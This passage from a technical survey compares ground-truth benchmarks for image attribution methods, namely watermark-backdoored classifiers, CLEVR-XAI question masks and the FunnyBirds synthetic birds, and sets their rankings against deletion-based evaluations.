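$T$ starts at 1 and should fall to 0, while $Y$ starts at 0 and should rise to 1. The combined score is the average of $Y^2 + (1-T)^2$ over the images, which is 2 for a full recovery. Suppose the watermark raises an image's target logit from 2 to 12 and lowers its true logit from 9 to 3. If restoring some pixels brings the target logit to 4 and the true logit to 6, then $T = 0.2$, $Y = 0.5$ and the score for that image is 0.89.

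Using both classes guards against maps that work like adversarial attacks, suppressing the target class without restoring the true one. The protection is incomplete, because the score has no upper limit. If the target logit fell to −3, below its clean value, $T$ would be −0.5 and its term would be 2.25 instead of 1.

The same formulas work with probabilities in place of logits. Yang and colleagues found that the attribution methods performed consistently under the two versions within each dataset. This is some evidence that the choice between logit and probability matters less when the clean and watermarked images fix both ends of the scale.

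Gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and related methods generally beat Grad-CAM and FullGrad at finding the watermark. Gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10, and methods related to Integrated Gradients did best on traffic signs. Yang and colleagues had used the same benchmark to decide whether each family should use absolute values and whether it should explain logits or probabilities. They left out LRP, RISE, LIME and occlusion.

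The benchmark includes no ordinary deletion ranking for the backdoored networks, so it does not show whether deletion would have favoured the same methods. The comparison would require only a standard deletion test on the same watermarked images, with no new training.

A planted trigger doesn't always make a usable test. Yang and colleagues also tried a nearly invisible trigger that differs from image to image, but they dropped it for ImageNet because restoring pixels at random was enough to undo its effect.

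### Asking about one object

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, use a question to decide which pixels matter, without altering the images or the network. Each image is a computer-drawn scene of 3 to 10 objects on a grey floor, and the network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?"

For 39,761 simple questions, the correct mask covers the one object that the question is about. Another 100,000 questions involve counting, comparing or locating objects, and no single mask is clearly right for them. Arras and colleagues made four masks for each of these questions, ranging from one that covers only the objects the question singles out to one that covers every object in the scene. The ranking of the attribution methods stayed largely the same across the masks.

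They score a map in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total score that lies inside the mask. Rank accuracy uses only the order of the pixels: if the mask has $K$ pixels, it is the share of the map's $K$ highest-ranked pixels that lie inside. The table shows averages for simple questions that the network answered correctly:

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Rank accuracy, objects over 1,000 pixels |
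|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

Grad-CAM comes last overall but ties with the gradient map on large objects, so its poor result is largely due to its coarse maps. Arras and colleagues also chose the best version of each method using the same masks they used for scoring. That choice matters a lot for Integrated Gradients, which reached only 0.27 on both measures with its usual black reference image. Samek, a coauthor, is one of the inventors of LRP, though LRP's lead is large.

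The design guarantees that the object being asked about contains the answer, and the network answers 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, but it may still use pixels outside that object. Arras and colleagues concede that a shadow can reveal an object's shape. The network might also use the sizes of neighbouring objects to determine whether a sphere is tiny.

To check their assumption, they looked at questions about colour alone, because an object's colour is visible only on the object. The scores hardly changed, with LRP's mass accuracy rising from 0.85 to 0.87. But this check relies on attribution maps to show which parts of the image the network uses, and the benchmark is supposed to test those maps. Even for colour, the grey floor could be a suppressor variable, like the patch of wall in the earlier example. A more direct check would be to change the floor and see whether the network's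 answers change.

Arras and colleagues make two criticisms of pixel perturbation. The first, a familiar one, is that altered images may lie outside the training data. The second is that an explanation concerns the current decision, while the test measures how the decision changes when pixels are altered. The second criticism is less convincing, because it is hard to say what it means for a network to use a pixel without asking what would happen if the pixel were different.

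CLEVR-XAI includes no deletion test on its own network, so it offers no direct comparison with deletion rankings. It notes a conflict with ROAR, in which Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ordering, and suggests that ROAR may stray too far from the original network. But the two studies used different networks, images and tasks, so the conflict alone doesn't show which result is wrong.

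### Birds with removable parts

The artificial birds created for *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) allow a direct comparison. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The computer deletes a part by redrawing the bird without it, which leaves no hole. Half of the training images have parts missing at random, and each of these counts as an example of every species that matches the remaining parts, so the network learns to handle incomplete birds.

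The designers know which sets of parts are enough to identify each species. If only one species combines a certain beak with a certain tail, those two parts suffice. For a map that marks the set of parts $P$, and sufficient sets $S_1, S_2, \dots$, the known-answer score is

$$\max_i \frac{|P \cap S_i|}{|S_i|}$$

averaged over the images that the network classifies correctly.

Hesse and colleagues confirmed that a bird with no parts can't be classified better than chance, so the background doesn't reveal the species. The guarantee is weaker when more than one set of parts is enough to identify the bird. If the beak and tail are enough, but so are the wings and feet, the network may use one pair while the map highlights the other and still gets a perfect score.

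Their deletion check removes all the parts that a map marks and counts how often the predicted species changes. The table puts it next to the known-answer score for three networks, with higher values better throughout:

| Method | VGG16, known | VGG16, deletion | ResNet-50, known | ResNet-50, deletion | ViT, known | ViT, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
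| LIME | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| RISE | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Gradient times input | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

On VGG16, the two rankings are identical. On the other two networks, they differ only in the order of the top two methods, whose scores are almost equal. Deletion can therefore recover the right ranking when it removes whole parts cleanly and the network has learned to handle images with missing parts.

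The two scores agree partly because both depend on the same marked parts and improve when a map marks more of them. A map that marked all five parts would get a perfect known-answer score and an almost perfect deletion score. Hesse and colleagues therefore add a separate penalty for marking parts or background objects that the network doesn't need.

Their other deletion test removes one part at a time and correlates the drops in the logit with the map's scores for those parts. Its ranking of the methods correlates with the known-answer ranking at 0.50 on VGG16, 0 on ResNet-50 and 0.04 on the vision transformer. These figures leave out LIME, which gives no graded scores. On the transformer, RISE ranks first of seven methods in this test but fifth in the known-answer ranking.

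This doesn't prove the single-part test wrong. The design determines which parts are enough to identify a bird, but not how much weight the network gives to each. Hesse and colleagues estimate those weights by deletion, so their "ground truth" for a part's importance can't serve as an independent check on a deletion result.

### From planted evidence to photographs

In their later study of ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues ran 19 versions of attribution methods through the single-part test on FunnyBirds and two deletion tests on photographs. One is their single-patch test with a fine-tuned network, and the other is an ordinary cumulative test on an unchanged network. The table shows where some of the methods ranked:

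| Method | FunnyBirds, one part | ImageNet, one patch | ImageNet, cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | 1 | 5 | 18 |
| RISE | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients, random references | 3 | 1 | 15 |
| Grad-CAM | 5 (tied) | 2 (tied) | 1 (tied) |
| Gradient times input | 10 | 15 | 19 |

Over all 19, the FunnyBirds ranking correlates at 0.67 with the single-patch ranking but only at 0.38 with the cumulative one. The FunnyBirds results thus agree better with a test of the same design than with the usual deletion test. Both correlations are rough, because the FunnyBirds scores lie between 0.479 and 0.587 on a scale where 0.5 means no correlation. Retraining the network changed Integrated Gradients' score by 0.022, twice its lead over RISE.

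Evidence in photographs is also often spread out and redundant, like the two eyes in the earlier example. A planted trigger such as a watermark is a single cause in a known place, and removing it reverses the prediction, so it can't test how a measure handles spread-out, redundant evidence. FunnyBirds has some redundancy, but only among five clearly separate parts.

Making the scenes look more realistic doesn't remove this difference. Hesse and colleagues tried photographic backgrounds and textured parts in FunnyBirds, but the results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore both. Networks trained on real photographs do use the background.

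A backdoored network may also process its trigger differently from natural features. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that the hidden layers of these networks separate triggered images from ordinary ones, and they leave the question of how this affects attribution methods for future work.

Poor results on planted evidence should be interpreted as cautiously as good ones. Grad-CAM's coarse maps put it at a disadvantage when the target is a small object or a fine watermark, but Arras and colleagues note that the object in a classification photograph often fills much of the frame. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) uses FunnyBirds and the single-patch ImageNet test on the same three architectures, and reports the results separately instead of averaging them into one ranking.
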